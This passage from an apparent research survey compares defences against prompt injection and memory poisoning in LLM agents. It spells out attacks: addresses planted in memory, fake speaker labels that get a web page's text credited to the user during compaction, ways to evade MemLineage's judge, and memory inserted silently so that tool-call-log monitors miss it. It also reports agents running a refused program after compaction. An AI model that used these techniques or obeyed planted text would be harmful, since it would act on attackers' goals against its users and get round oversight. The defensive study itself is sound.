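A label spreads to everything the labelled data touches. This spread, called *label creep*, gets worse the longer an agent works. If one tool result in ten is untrusted, independently of the others, an ordinary agent's context has only a 12 percent chance of staying trusted through 20 results. A purchasing agent that reads suppliers' websites and emails would lose its trusted context almost immediately.

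Better models still complete fewer tasks when CaMeL's policy checks are on. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in 2026, turning on the checks cut completion from 67 to 37.5 percent with GPT-5.2 and from 71 to 37.5 percent with MiMo-v2.5.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on 21 Slack tasks. An ELBA agent writes short programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can reject forbidden actions before the program runs. The agent can read data and then decide what to do next, usually by handing the data to a sub-agent that loses permissions once it has read something untrusted. Across four models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, ELBA completed 64 of 84 tasks without policies and CaMeL completed 61. With policies, ELBA completed 37 and CaMeL completed 20.

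None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded on these models, even with the policies off, so these attacks could not show any security benefit from the policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse attack by replacing a sub-agent's task with the attacker's text whenever the sub-agent read an injection. ELBA resisted all 2,940 attempts with policies and 70 percent without. Under this attack, it completed 44 percent of tasks with policies and 73 percent without.

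How much labelling appears to reduce an agent's usefulness also depends on the comparison. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier tests compared labelled agents, which had to work alone, with ordinary agents that could take any action without asking. In practice, many ordinary agents ask the user to approve each action with consequences. With the model o3-mini, such an agent completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without needing an approval, while FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1 percent by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them.

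Labelling is a large burden compared with leaving the agent unsupervised, but it saves work for a user who would otherwise have to approve everything. Users may also review each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, since people who see constant security prompts start to approve them without reading.

### Better tracking or better isolation?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that nobody yet knows how to track labels precisely through a language model. It suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each input, removing inputs to see how the output changes, or studying the model's internals.

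The first two would replace a label that is certain but very broad with an estimate. For example, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep on one agent but missed a real flow in 3.9 percent of episodes.

FIDES and CaMeL avoid much of this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. The quarantined model's output still gets the join of all its inputs' labels, but that broad label applies only to the variable holding the output. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar benefit in multi-agent systems, where assigning sensitive tool calls to specific agents reduced how much useful work the labels blocked.

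Isolation works when the planner can choose its steps without knowing what the text says. Costa and colleagues classify 95 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 90 percent of its travel tasks this way, but only about 56 percent of the banking tasks and 57 percent of the Slack tasks. In the rest, the user has asked the agent to act on what it reads, for example by paying a bill as a file instructs. Even perfect tracking wouldn't help with those tasks, because the file does determine the payment, and someone has to decide whether to allow that.

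### Who can remove a label?

An explicit decision to remove or relax a label is called *declassification*. Specialists often use that word only for secrecy labels and call removing an untrusted label *endorsement*.

Prudentia leaves the decision to the user. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 37, while both completed a similar share of tasks. But endorsing an email endorses everything in it, including any line the user overlooked.

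FIDES can relax a label when the answer is small. If the quarantined model may only return yes or no, an attacker controls a single bit, which can't contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test. A small answer can still do harm, since one bit can decide whether the agent cancels an order, and five bits can select which of 32 contacts receives the customer's record.

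The planner can make the decision too. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, whose planner may write endorsements into its program. The planner first practises on simulated data, then writes any endorsements before it reads real outside data, so an attacker can't persuade it to add one. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack, but it also can't pay a real bill from a file. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data can't expose secret data, so a mistaken endorsement affects only integrity.

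In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a separate model call for decisions about private data. That model compares the protected records with the proposed message without seeing the conversation, so it is harder to manipulate, but it can still be wrong.

The narrowest approach uses ordinary code. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lets a model propose a value from untrusted text, but trusted code has to check the value and release it for one particular field. For instance, a file path from an error log can be used as the path of the file to edit, but it can't be used to choose the tool or count as an approval. For the supplier's address, a developer could write a rule that accepts only recipients the user has already approved for order records. The rule would block a thief's address, but also the supplier's real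 new address until the user approved it.

### Sources that someone trusted by mistake

All of this depends on how the sources are labelled. If someone marks a source as trusted, the software never tracks data from it, and the proofs still hold because they take the labels as given.

Benchmarks make labelling look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That is a reasonable way to test the policy checks, but it means none of those attacks could come through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. Operators can't label fields this way because they don't know which ones future attacks will use.

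FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also trust the user's messages. The "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier put a company's text into the user's input box, so these systems would treat an advertisement as the user's request.

Memory can be mislabelled in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let a website or document write instructions into the app's memories. The app then kept sending the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. An operator might well label this kind of memory trusted, since it is supposed to hold the user's own preferences. The agent would then read the note about the supplier's address on Thursday as trusted data, and every policy check would pass.

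## How can a label survive storage and return in a later session?

An "untrusted" label can stop Thursday's email only if the note about the supplier's address still has it when the agent reads the note. The label is most likely to disappear when the memory writer creates the note. The supplier's page had a label on Monday, but the note is new text that the agent itself wrote.

### What a signature can't show

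One way to protect a memory is to have each writer sign the entries it adds. The writer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the entry's exact contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check who wrote the entry and whether it has changed since. This stops an outsider who breaks into the database from adding entries under the agent's name.

Signatures don't help with the supplier's address. The agent's memory writer wrote "User sends late-delivery claims to [new address]," so the signature on that note is valid. The defender needs to know what the writer had read, and the signature only proves who wrote the note.

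Xu and colleagues measured how often consolidation loses this information. They had six small models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) write memories for 96 malicious scenarios based on AgentDojo. Between 96 and 100 percent of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The attacks succeeded 49 percent of the time when the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the memories, and 5 to 13 percent of the time with the other five. A low attack success rate therefore did not show that the memories had recorded where their content came from.

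Those writers had instructions to produce helpful memories but none to keep track of sources. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for the source in the text of the memory. Without a check on the agent's later actions, this prompt didn't reduce successful attacks in three of four tests. With Qwen2.5-3B, successful attacks rose from 26 to 29 of 30 on synthetic scenarios and from 8 to 21 of 96 on AgentDojo scenarios. With Llama 3 8B, they stayed at 30 of 30. In the fourth test, on recorded agent runs, the success rate fell from 100 percent to zero, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how they converted the data.

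The software therefore has to store the note's source in a separate field that the model can't write to, not only in the note's text. Something also has to check that field before the agent acts.

### Saving the label beside the note

When the agent writes an entry to memory, NeuroTaint saves the current taint labels in such a field next to the text. At the end of the session, it also saves its graph of tool calls, sources and memory operations to disk. On Thursday, NeuroTaint reloads the graph. When the agent retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the label and the link to Monday's page.

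NeuroTaint runs its usual tests only when the agent makes a sink call, such as sending the email. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm, since an agent can read a note without using it.

Cai and colleagues found that NeuroTaint caught 28 of 30 cases in which content crossed into another session or to another agent, while a baseline based on FIDES caught 5. The baseline loses its labels when a session ends, so the gap mostly shows that saving labels helps. It doesn't show that NeuroTaint's graph is better than another way of saving them. With only 30 cases, NeuroTaint's true detection rate could plausibly be between 79 and 98 percent.

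Cai and colleagues attribute the two misses to the comparison at the sink, where too little of the source's meaning remained to pass the threshold. A saved label identifies the old page to examine, but the detector still has to match that page to the email. NeuroTaint caught 7 of the 10 real cases of propagation on Mem0, a widely used memory store for agents. This was its lowest score on any of the 20 agent frameworks, but ten cases are too few to show that Mem0 is harder than the others.

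NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted, so it could show an investigator that a website led to Thursday's email, but it would not have stopped the email. Each run takes about a quarter of a second.

The saved label is also easy to lose or change. A program that copies only a note's text into another database loses the label. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that anyone who can write to the store unnoticed could also relabel its entries. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mandatory layer beneath the agent that would label individual memory items, so that no component could skip labeling.

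### Which sources does a note inherit from?

On Monday, the memory writer's context probably contains more than the supplier's page, and may include the user's requests, an order history and several other pages. If notes inherit labels from all of these sources, almost every note will be labeled untrusted, but if they inherit from too few, an attacker's text can be labeled trusted.

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage records the *parents* of each new entry, which are the texts in the context when the model wrote it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the entry. The writer signs the text, parents, weights and resulting trust level together, so changing the label later breaks the signature. A log that only allows additions records every entry, including deleted ones.

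The trust level *t* runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external content, with 1 and 2 for derived entries. Higher numbers are less safe. For a new entry *c* with parents *p*, the rule is

*t*(*c*) = maxₚ 1[*w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*] · *t*(*p*)

Here *w* is the weight of the link and *τ* is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if *w* is above *τ* and 0 otherwise, so the entry takes the worst trust level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough.

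Suppose the supplier's page has level 3 and a weight of 0.9, the order history has level 0 and a weight of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.3. Both weights are above the threshold, so both links count and the note gets level 3. On Thursday, a gate checks the labels of the memories behind the proposed email and blocks it.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of strong links. If *p*₀ → *p*₁ → … → *p*ₖ = *c*, then

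*t*(*p*₀) ≥ 2 and *w*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ₊₁) > *τ* for every link ⟹ *t*(*c*) ≥ 2

The proof follows the chain one link at a time. A strong link passes on at least level 2, so each later entry in the chain also has at least level 2, regardless of how many sessions pass in between. But the theorem adds little to the rule because it takes the weights as given. In practice, the label's survival depends on measuring the influence correctly.

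MemLineage offers three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context. Another uses a judge model to score each parent's influence, which adds a model call for every memory the agent writes. The third adds up attention weights, which requires an open model, and Ouyang and Hou haven't tested it yet.

### Five rewrites

A judge that gives lower scores after each rewrite can lose the label. Ouyang and Hou worked through a case in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70 percent of the weight before it:

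| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four rewrites, the last one narrowly, and disappears at the fifth because the link is too weak. With a threshold of 0.50, it disappears at the third rewrite. With a threshold of 0.10, it survives all five, but it would disappear at the eighth if the pattern continued. An agent that reorganised its memory every night would reach the eighth rewrite in just over a week.

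The threshold is the amount of outside influence that the system ignores, so a lower threshold is safer.

These weights are assumptions. Ouyang and Hou call the pattern realistic, but the numbers came from a script, and no real judge scored any rewrites. The weights may not decline steadily, because each one compares an entry with the one directly before it, and the fifth version of a note can depend on the fourth as heavily as the second depends on the first. If every link scored 0.9, the label would survive any number of rewrites.

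Merging could be the bigger danger. Suppose the memory writer combines the supplier note with 30 others into a single profile of the user's habits. A judge could reasonably give the note a low score because it contributed one line out of 31, and the label could then disappear in a single step. But that line contains the whole address, and it is the only line that matters when the agent sends a claim.

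Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids this problem but causes the opposite one, label creep. The merged profile would inherit the external label from the one bad note, and so would everything the agent later derived from the profile. Because the labels are stored, the creep would continue across sessions.

### When the software finds no parent

If no parent has a weight above the threshold, MemLineage assigns level 0, which means trusted, to the entry. Ouyang and Hou first call this choice conservative because it avoids marking an entry as descended from untrusted data without evidence. Later they acknowledge that it is also the most permissive choice for the gate. An attacker who gets the judge to score every parent low can turn outside text into a trusted memory.

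MemLineage makes this harder by passing each parent to the judge as quoted text, with an instruction to treat it as data. It also sends at most 20 parents and cuts each one off at 2,000 characters. These limits keep an attacker from flooding the judge with text, but a sentence planted past the cutoff in a long page never reaches the judge.

Connection failures may also be a problem. According to the paper, the software returns a low weight when it can't reach the judge, which "triggers safety". But under the printed rule, a low weight has the opposite effect because it removes the parent from the calculation. If the program works as described, a timeout could cause it to trust a note from a stranger's website.

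A note's list of parents can also be incomplete from the start. By default, MemLineage treats the results of the agent's latest retrieval as the parents of the next note, but a memory writer that runs at the end of a session summarises the whole session. If the agent read the supplier's page and then looked up something else, the page would not be on the list unless another part of the program declared it as a parent.

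Ouyang and Hou tested three ways an informed attacker might exploit these weaknesses, each with a few scripted checks. All three worked against the default settings:

- The agent stored a note without declaring its untrusted parent, and the gate let the resulting action through.
- An untrusted parent had a weight of only 0.20, with a threshold of 0.30, while trusted parents had high weights. The gate let this through as well, but blocked the action when the weight was 0.50.
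- The label disappeared after five rewrites, as in the table above.

Stricter settings stopped all three. They refuse sensitive actions that rely on a memory without parents, count any link with a weight above zero, and lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocks reminders that the user dictated, because a direct instruction from the user has no parents. The user would have to confirm these reminders, or the software would have to record the original request as a trusted parent. The second setting had no downside in the tests, but a real judge may rarely give a score of exactly zero, and the setting would then amount to labelling everything in the context.

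### What a scripted test can show

In the main test of MemLineage, a program played both the attacker and the agent. The table shows whether each attack led to a sensitive action.

| Defence | Entry from an unknown writer | Planted record of past experience, signed by the agent | Outside content that the agent rewrote and signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
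| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The middle row confirms that a signature stops only writers without a key. The bottom row shows that MemLineage's code applies its rule correctly when the software has recorded the right parents. Ouyang and Hou ran the test 1,000 times and got identical results, as expected from a program with no randomness. The attack success rate of zero therefore does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

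The test also gave every parent a weight of 1, the simplest setting, so it can't show whether a judge would choose good weights or whether weights work better than labelling the whole context.

In another scripted comparison, labelling the whole context blocked the same three attacks, but it also blocked all 13 legitimate actions in which the context contained untrusted text. A finer check allowed 9 of those 13 actions. It specifies which sources may supply each argument of an action, and if an untrusted source supplied one, it looks for a replacement from a trusted source. For example, the gate could replace a stranger's account number with the one on a verified bill. Withholding stored memories from the agent stopped the attacks, but it also stopped all four ordinary uses of memory in the test.

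Ouyang and Hou also ran a few trials with real models. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved the summary and proposed an action. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, no sensitive call went through in the same number of trials. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, so its trials provide no evidence about the defence. The combined difference, 7 of 30 against 0 of 30, is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the trials used one workflow.

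MemLineage's gate was also tested on six AgentDojo banking cases, using an agent set up to trust its tools' output. The attack succeeded in all six cases without MemLineage and in none with it. When the gate could replace untrusted arguments, the agent completed four of the six legitimate tasks, compared with two without a defence. However, the correct payment details came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real system would need its own trusted source for them. AgentDojo has no persistent memory, so these cases don't test whether labels survive storage.

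### Limiting what a memory can authorise

PPMF, the gate by Xu and colleagues, lets the agent use any memory as information but allows only some memories to justify actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

The platform, meaning the software around the model, stores each memory's text along with its source, trust level, history of changes and risk labels. The model writes only the text, so the words "user-confirmed" in a note have no effect. The trust levels are, from lowest to highest:

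unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

The central rule applies to each *claim* in a memory, which is a part that could supply an argument of an action, such as a recipient or an account number:

auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* ∈ supp(*q*) }

Here *q* is the claim and supp(*q*) is the set of observations that support it. A claim has no more authority than the least trusted observation that supports it. If a web page and the user's order history both contributed to the supplier's address, the address counts as external. A trusted tool can't raise the trust level either, because its output takes the lowest level among the data it read.

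The gate then compares this level with the risk of the action:

| Action | Minimum trust required |
|---|---|
| Search, retrieve or inspect | External |
| Open a saved workflow or navigate to an account | User history |
| Send an email, post or delete a file | User-confirmed |
| Buy, book or pay | User-confirmed |
| Change a password or secret | User-confirmed |

To apply the table, the gate must identify which memories support the action. If the proposed call names specific memories, the gate uses those. Otherwise, it converts the call's arguments to a standard form and looks for the same web address, file, account or recipient in the memories' records. If several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the lowest trust level. If the match is partial or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as support. A confirmation for one supplier therefore can't authorise an email to another.

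On Thursday, the gate would match the new claims address to Monday's note, find that the note's source is external, and block the email until the user confirmed the address. The agent could still tell the user what the note says.

With complete and correct records, the gate blocked every attack in all the tests. In the largest set based on recorded agent runs, it blocked all 629 attacks and allowed all 97 confirmed actions. This result largely follows from the design, because the researchers defined an attack as a high-risk action without the user's authorisation, and the gate refuses every high-risk action that lacks a recorded confirmation. As with MemLineage, the tests show that the program follows its rule.

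In the table of actions, the source label's distinction between external content and user history matters only for navigation. Even a genuine entry in the user's own history can't authorise an email, because emails require confirmation. For the actions that could do the most harm, PPMF depends mainly on an accurate record of what the user has approved.

### Missing records and false ones

Xu and colleagues removed or changed some of the records in the set of 726 scenarios to find out when the gate would fail.

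| Problem with the records | Share affected | Attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing | 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing | 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing | 20% | 0% | 78.4% |
| External source recorded as user history | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation forged | 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risky action recorded as read-only | 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

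Missing records prevented some of the user's legitimate actions but didn't help the attacker. PPMF treats a missing source as unknown, which is its lowest level, whereas MemLineage treats an entry without a strong parent as trusted. PPMF's default is much safer for a defender who expects gaps in the records.

False records were worse, raising attack success to roughly the share of records the researchers had falsified. This suggests that nothing else in the system caught the error. Recording external sources as user history did no harm, which confirms that the gate relies on confirmations for high-risk actions. The researchers say PPMF isn't meant to resist forged records, and they suggest protecting confirmations with signatures and a log that can't be edited.

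A failed memory search can look like a missing record. When the researchers added 20 irrelevant memories and limited retrieval to ten, the agent found the relevant confirmation in 79.4 percent of cases, and the gate blocked the actions in the remaining cases. When the agent could retrieve 20 memories, the gate allowed 99 percent of the confirmed actions.

In a test with a working memory store, PPMF added only about 0.15 milliseconds to each case. The larger burden is on the user's attention. In 50 cases where support was missing, one confirmation was enough for the agent to continue. The study didn't test whether people would keep reading the requests after months of use, and it left out attackers who trick a user into giving a genuine confirmation.

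### Keeping stored content away from the decision

In the designs above, the agent normally reads the note before anything checks the result. Two coarser designs apply their controls before the stored text reaches the model that makes decisions.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied text that spreads from one agent to another through their stored files. They describe the dangerous sequence as

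*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃)

An agent may write outside content to a file, a model may later read that file, and the agent may then take a high-risk action. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this sequence because they treat each operation separately, and neither writing nor reading is dangerous alone.

Their defence, RTW-A, tries to break the sequence at several points. It keeps files with outside content from returning to the model's context, protects the configuration files that the agent loads at the start of a session, and keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. If the agent has to read something external, RTW-A limits the high-risk actions the agent can take afterwards. Zha and Wang prove that these measures stop outside content from completing the sequence, and they report that RTW-A blocked every attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued.

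On Thursday, RTW-A would either keep Monday's note away from the model or restrict what the agent could do after reading it. RTW-A doesn't need to determine whether the page influenced a particular email, so the restriction could also stop emails that had nothing to do with the note.

*SPA* separates the contents of a stored item from its description. As in CaMeL, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. SPA stores the results of the plan as separate items, each with its own label. When the next request arrives, the planner can read each item's description, which covers what kind of data it holds and why the agent collected it, but not its contents.

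On Monday, the planner might write the description "address for late-delivery claims, from the supplier's website" before the agent opens the page, so the page can't change the description to "the user's usual address". On Thursday, the planner can decide to use the item without reading it. SPA then restores the item's label and checks every step of the new plan. If the plan sends untrusted data to a tool that requires trusted data, SPA rejects the whole plan before any step runs. The planner can't revise a rejected plan, because an attacker might be able to influence a series of revisions.

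This design avoids provenance laundering differently from the others, because no memory writer turns the page into a statement about the user's habits. The item keeps the label it received on Monday, and any summary of it carries the same label.

The storage test for SPA splits AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, with later requests using results from earlier ones. GPT-5.4 nano is the planner. The table shows averages over the four sets of tasks.

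| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner can read stored contents, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the contents reduced task completion by only about three percentage points. When an earlier request had stored a suitable item, the planner retrieved it from the description alone 95 percent of the time. Most of the drop in task completion came from the label checks. SPA rejected about 45 percent of the plans because of these checks, typically when a plan passed outside data to a tool that required more trusted data.

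Too few attacks succeeded to show what effect the labels had. The success rate was below 1 percent with the stored contents visible and no checks, and 0.2 percent with the checks on. AgentDojo counted two of the attacks in that 0.2 percent as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan, and at such a low rate those two may be all of them. The developers acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests poisoning that takes effect later.

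### Two versions of the supplier's address

The designs differ most in the harder version of the example, where the page names only the regional office and the address comes from the user's contact list.

| Design | The page contains the new address | The page names an office in the contact list | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | Alarm after the email | Alarm if the judge predicts a different action without the page | An audit after each run |
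| MemLineage | Blocks the email or substitutes a trusted address, if it recorded the page as a parent | May allow the email | Under a millisecond per operation, plus a model call per note if it uses a judge |
| PPMF | Asks the user to confirm | Allows the email if the user has already confirmed this recipient | A confirmation for each new recipient |
| RTW-A | Withholds the note or limits later actions | The same | Less use of memory, and limits on unrelated actions |
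| SPA | Rejects the plan | Rejects the plan if it uses the note | Task completion falls from 62.5% to 35.3% |

MemLineage's gate checks the memories that the email's arguments mention, and PPMF's gate gives priority to exact matches. In the harder version, the address matches the contact list exactly, while the note contains only the words "regional office". Either gate could therefore approve the email because the address is in the contact list, even though the note determined which contact the agent chose. Checking individual arguments lets more legitimate work through, but it can miss this kind of influence.

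RTW-A and SPA handle the harder version because they don't depend on finding the note's words in the email. RTW-A treats everything after the note as potentially influenced by it. SPA, like FIDES, labels an address untrusted if the agent looked it up using an untrusted name. If the user's request is clear enough for the planner to choose the supplier's usual contact directly, SPA can send the email without the note, so the note can't change the recipient.

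If the supplier really has changed its address, each design has a different drawback. MemLineage might replace the correct new address with the old one, and the claim could go to an inbox that nobody reads. SPA would report a failure. PPMF would ask the user, who could contact the supplier before answering. But if the user approved a thief's address without checking, PPMF would record it as confirmed. The agent could then use that address again without asking, unless the confirmation had expired.

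## What must the agent's software record for detection to be possible?

The defences in the previous section depend on records that ordinary agent software often doesn't keep. The software can drop the speaker's identity before a model summarises a conversation, and it can insert a memory into the model's context without logging the insertion. A detector that runs afterwards has to infer the missing information.

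### How a web page's text gets credited to the user

An agent's software normally stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a *role*, a separate field that shows whether the text came from the user, the model or a tool. Text from the supplier's website arrives through a web tool, so it has the tool role whatever the page contains.

A long session eventually fills the model's context, and the software has to compact the conversation by having a model summarise it. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine open-source coding agents prepare the conversation for this summary. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue send the summarising model the list of messages with the roles intact. Pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands first flatten the list into a single block of plain text, with a label before each message to identify the speaker.

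These five agents don't check whether a message already contains text that looks like a speaker label, so a file or web page can include a fake one. After flattening, the words that follow the fake label look exactly like something the user typed. The summarising model is asked to list the user's instructions, and it includes the planted one even when it works as intended. The software then discards the original conversation, which held the only evidence that the line came from outside.

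Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in tool output for all nine agents, then ran each agent's own formatting code and summary prompt five times with each of three models. A judge model checked whether each summary presented the approval as the user's instruction.

| Agent | How the summariser learns who spoke | Approval credited to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Labels in the text | 15 of 15 each |
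| OpenHands | Labels in the text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Labels in the text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate role field | 0 of 15 each |

With only 15 trials, an agent with a true failure rate of 18 percent would have no failures about one time in 20. But the four agents with separate roles had no failures in 60 trials combined, and the gap between the groups is far too large to be chance.

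The imitation label accounts for most of the effect. In a separate test of pi's summary prompt, models credited planted text to the user 87 percent of the time with the label and 6 percent without it. The agents that kept roles separate also often included the planted line in their summaries, but they attributed it to a document they had read. That is a good outcome for a defender because the summary preserved both the content and its origin.

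Dash and colleagues list compaction as one of four routes into an agent's memory. They attribute the loss of origin partly to summary prompts that don't ask for sources and partly to the models themselves. Dabirsiaghi argues that the code is at fault in the five flattening agents, because it removes the roles before the model receives the text. The table supports that argument for this attack, but it doesn't show that models always preserve an origin they are given. The small models that Xu and colleagues tested presented outside content as the user's history in nearly every memory they wrote, so separate roles may not be enough with a weaker model or a different prompt.

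### After the first summary

A planted line that survives an agent's first summary of a conversation is likely to survive when the agent summarises that summary. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 conversations five times in a row, and in each one the line was either in all five summaries or in none. In 18 of the conversations, the scoring method could not register a false attribution. In 34 of the other 36, the attribution result was the same in every round. The first compaction is therefore the one to protect, because later ones did not remove the line and rarely, if ever, restored its origin.

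Agents also act on these claims. In one test, the planted text was a restriction on which files the agent could edit. A new agent that received the summary planned around the restriction in 92 percent of trials, compared with 98 percent when the user had stated it and 6 percent when nobody had.

Dabirsiaghi then ran the whole sequence in pi, with a scripted user and a setup guide that the agent fetched from a web server. Before compaction, the agent inspected the program that the guide recommended and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the program in three of six sessions. In five matching sessions where the guide lacked the planted line, it never did. (In a sixth, the agent ran the program before compaction, so the session couldn't test the effect.)

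The agent had detected the problem in those three sessions, but the summary did not preserve its decision. In another test, Dabirsiaghi put a thorough written objection into each conversation before compacting it, and the agent ran the planted command in only 1 of 40 attempts. An agent's refusals are therefore worth recording somewhere that a summary can't overwrite, such as a separate list of the actions it declined and its reasons.

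### Repairing the code

The smallest fix is to *escape* any speaker labels that appear inside a message. Before flattening the conversation, the software changes that text so that it no longer works as a label. Web developers use the same method to stop a browser from running a visitor's comment as code.

Dabirsiaghi expects escaping to reduce the attack's success rate to that of unlabelled text, which was 6 percent for pi. This estimate comes from the trials without labels, not from running the repaired code. It may be optimistic, because a language model parses text less strictly than a browser and might still treat a slightly altered label as the start of a user's message. Keeping roles in a separate field avoids this problem because nothing written inside a message can change that field.

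Adding a warning to the summary prompt helps much less. Gemini CLI's prompt has a rule against obeying instructions found in the conversation history. When Dabirsiaghi applied that prompt to flattened conversations, models from three companies still attributed planted text to the user in 46 to 62 percent of trials, down from 53 to 86 percent without the rule. A model can follow the rule and still make this mistake, because it can record planted text as the user's request without obeying it.

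The software can also store each item in a summary with its source and keep that source through later summaries. Another repair is to give the summary its own role instead of returning it to the agent as a message from the user. Labelling systems such as FIDES trust the user's messages, so they would trust everything in a summary returned that way, including lines correctly attributed to a web page.

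### Checking a summary against the user's messages

An agent that flattens its conversations can still catch many false attributions afterwards, because its software has the real user messages in memory. Dabirsiaghi wrote a check that takes each claim the summary attributes to the user and compares it with those messages and with the untrusted text. In outline, it demotes a claim *c* if

sim(*c*, untrusted text) − sim(*c*, user's messages) > *θ*

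where sim measures how closely two texts match and *θ* is a margin that the operator sets. Demoting a claim means marking it as unattributed, so the information stays in the summary without the user's authority.

| Test | False attributions caught | Legitimate claims demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 0.05 | 82% | 9% |
| Margin of 0.15 | 77% | 2% |
| Margin of 0.40 | 56% | 0% |
| Claim must match the user's exact words | Nearly all | 72–100% |

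Exact matching fails because a good summary paraphrases. If a user writes three messages about keeping the tests passing, the summary may combine them into one sentence that the user never typed. Comparing that sentence's similarity to the user's messages with its similarity to a web page allows for this, because the paraphrase will usually be closer to the user's messages.

Suppose the purchasing agent compacts Monday's session, and the summary attributes the new claims address to the user. The address appears on the supplier's page but in none of the user's messages, so the check demotes the statement. If the user had written "use whatever address their website gives", the summary would be right that the user wants claims to go to that address. But the check would probably still demote the statement, because it would resemble the page much more than the user's request.

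At a margin of 0.15, the check demoted about six of 324 legitimate claims. If a summary contained 20 such claims and the errors were independent, the check would have a one-in-three chance of demoting at least one. That may be tolerable, since the agent can ask the user to repeat a preference. The rate is uncertain because the 324 claims came from only four sessions.

The catch rate is more doubtful. Dabirsiaghi wrote every test attack before designing the check, and an attacker who imitated the user's phrasing would probably get more than 23 percent of false claims through. The check compares text, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. But the user's messages form a short and complete list, so a claim that resembles none of them is more suspicious than one that resembles no known web page.

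### Memory that arrives without a log entry

Flattening a conversation removes the record of who said what, and an incomplete log can omit an event entirely. Many monitoring tools read only the *tool-call log*, which lists the tools the model called, in order. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied when this log shows that a stored memory came before a harmful action.

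In the main attack, a document leads the agent to save a rule about where to send email. In a later session, the user asks for an ordinary email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends it to an unauthorised address. If the agent reads its memory by calling a tool, the log shows a retrieval followed by an email. But some software searches the memory without a tool call and adds the results to the model's context, so the log shows only the email, even though the stored rule may have determined the recipient.

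In the example of the supplier's address, a log of Thursday's tool calls would show a memory search for OpenClaw, but could miss the memory entirely for HERMES, which loads it without a search.

Leong states the condition for complete coverage as

∀ *π* ∃ *r* ∈ *π* : observable(*r*) = 1

Here *π* is any route by which stored content can reach the action, *r* is a retrieval on that route, and observable(*r*) is 1 if the software logs the retrieval as a tool call. The condition requires every route to include at least one logged retrieval. If the agent has a logged search tool but the software also inserts recent notes without logging the retrieval, the condition fails, and an attacker can use the unlogged route.

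Leong tested logged retrieval with four models, two kinds of memory search and two harmful actions (sending email and sharing a document). In all 289 successful attacks, a retrieval came before the action. In another comparison using GPT-4.1, a classifier trained on tool-call logs flagged all 39 successful attacks that used a logged retrieval and none of the 57 in which the software inserted the memory silently.

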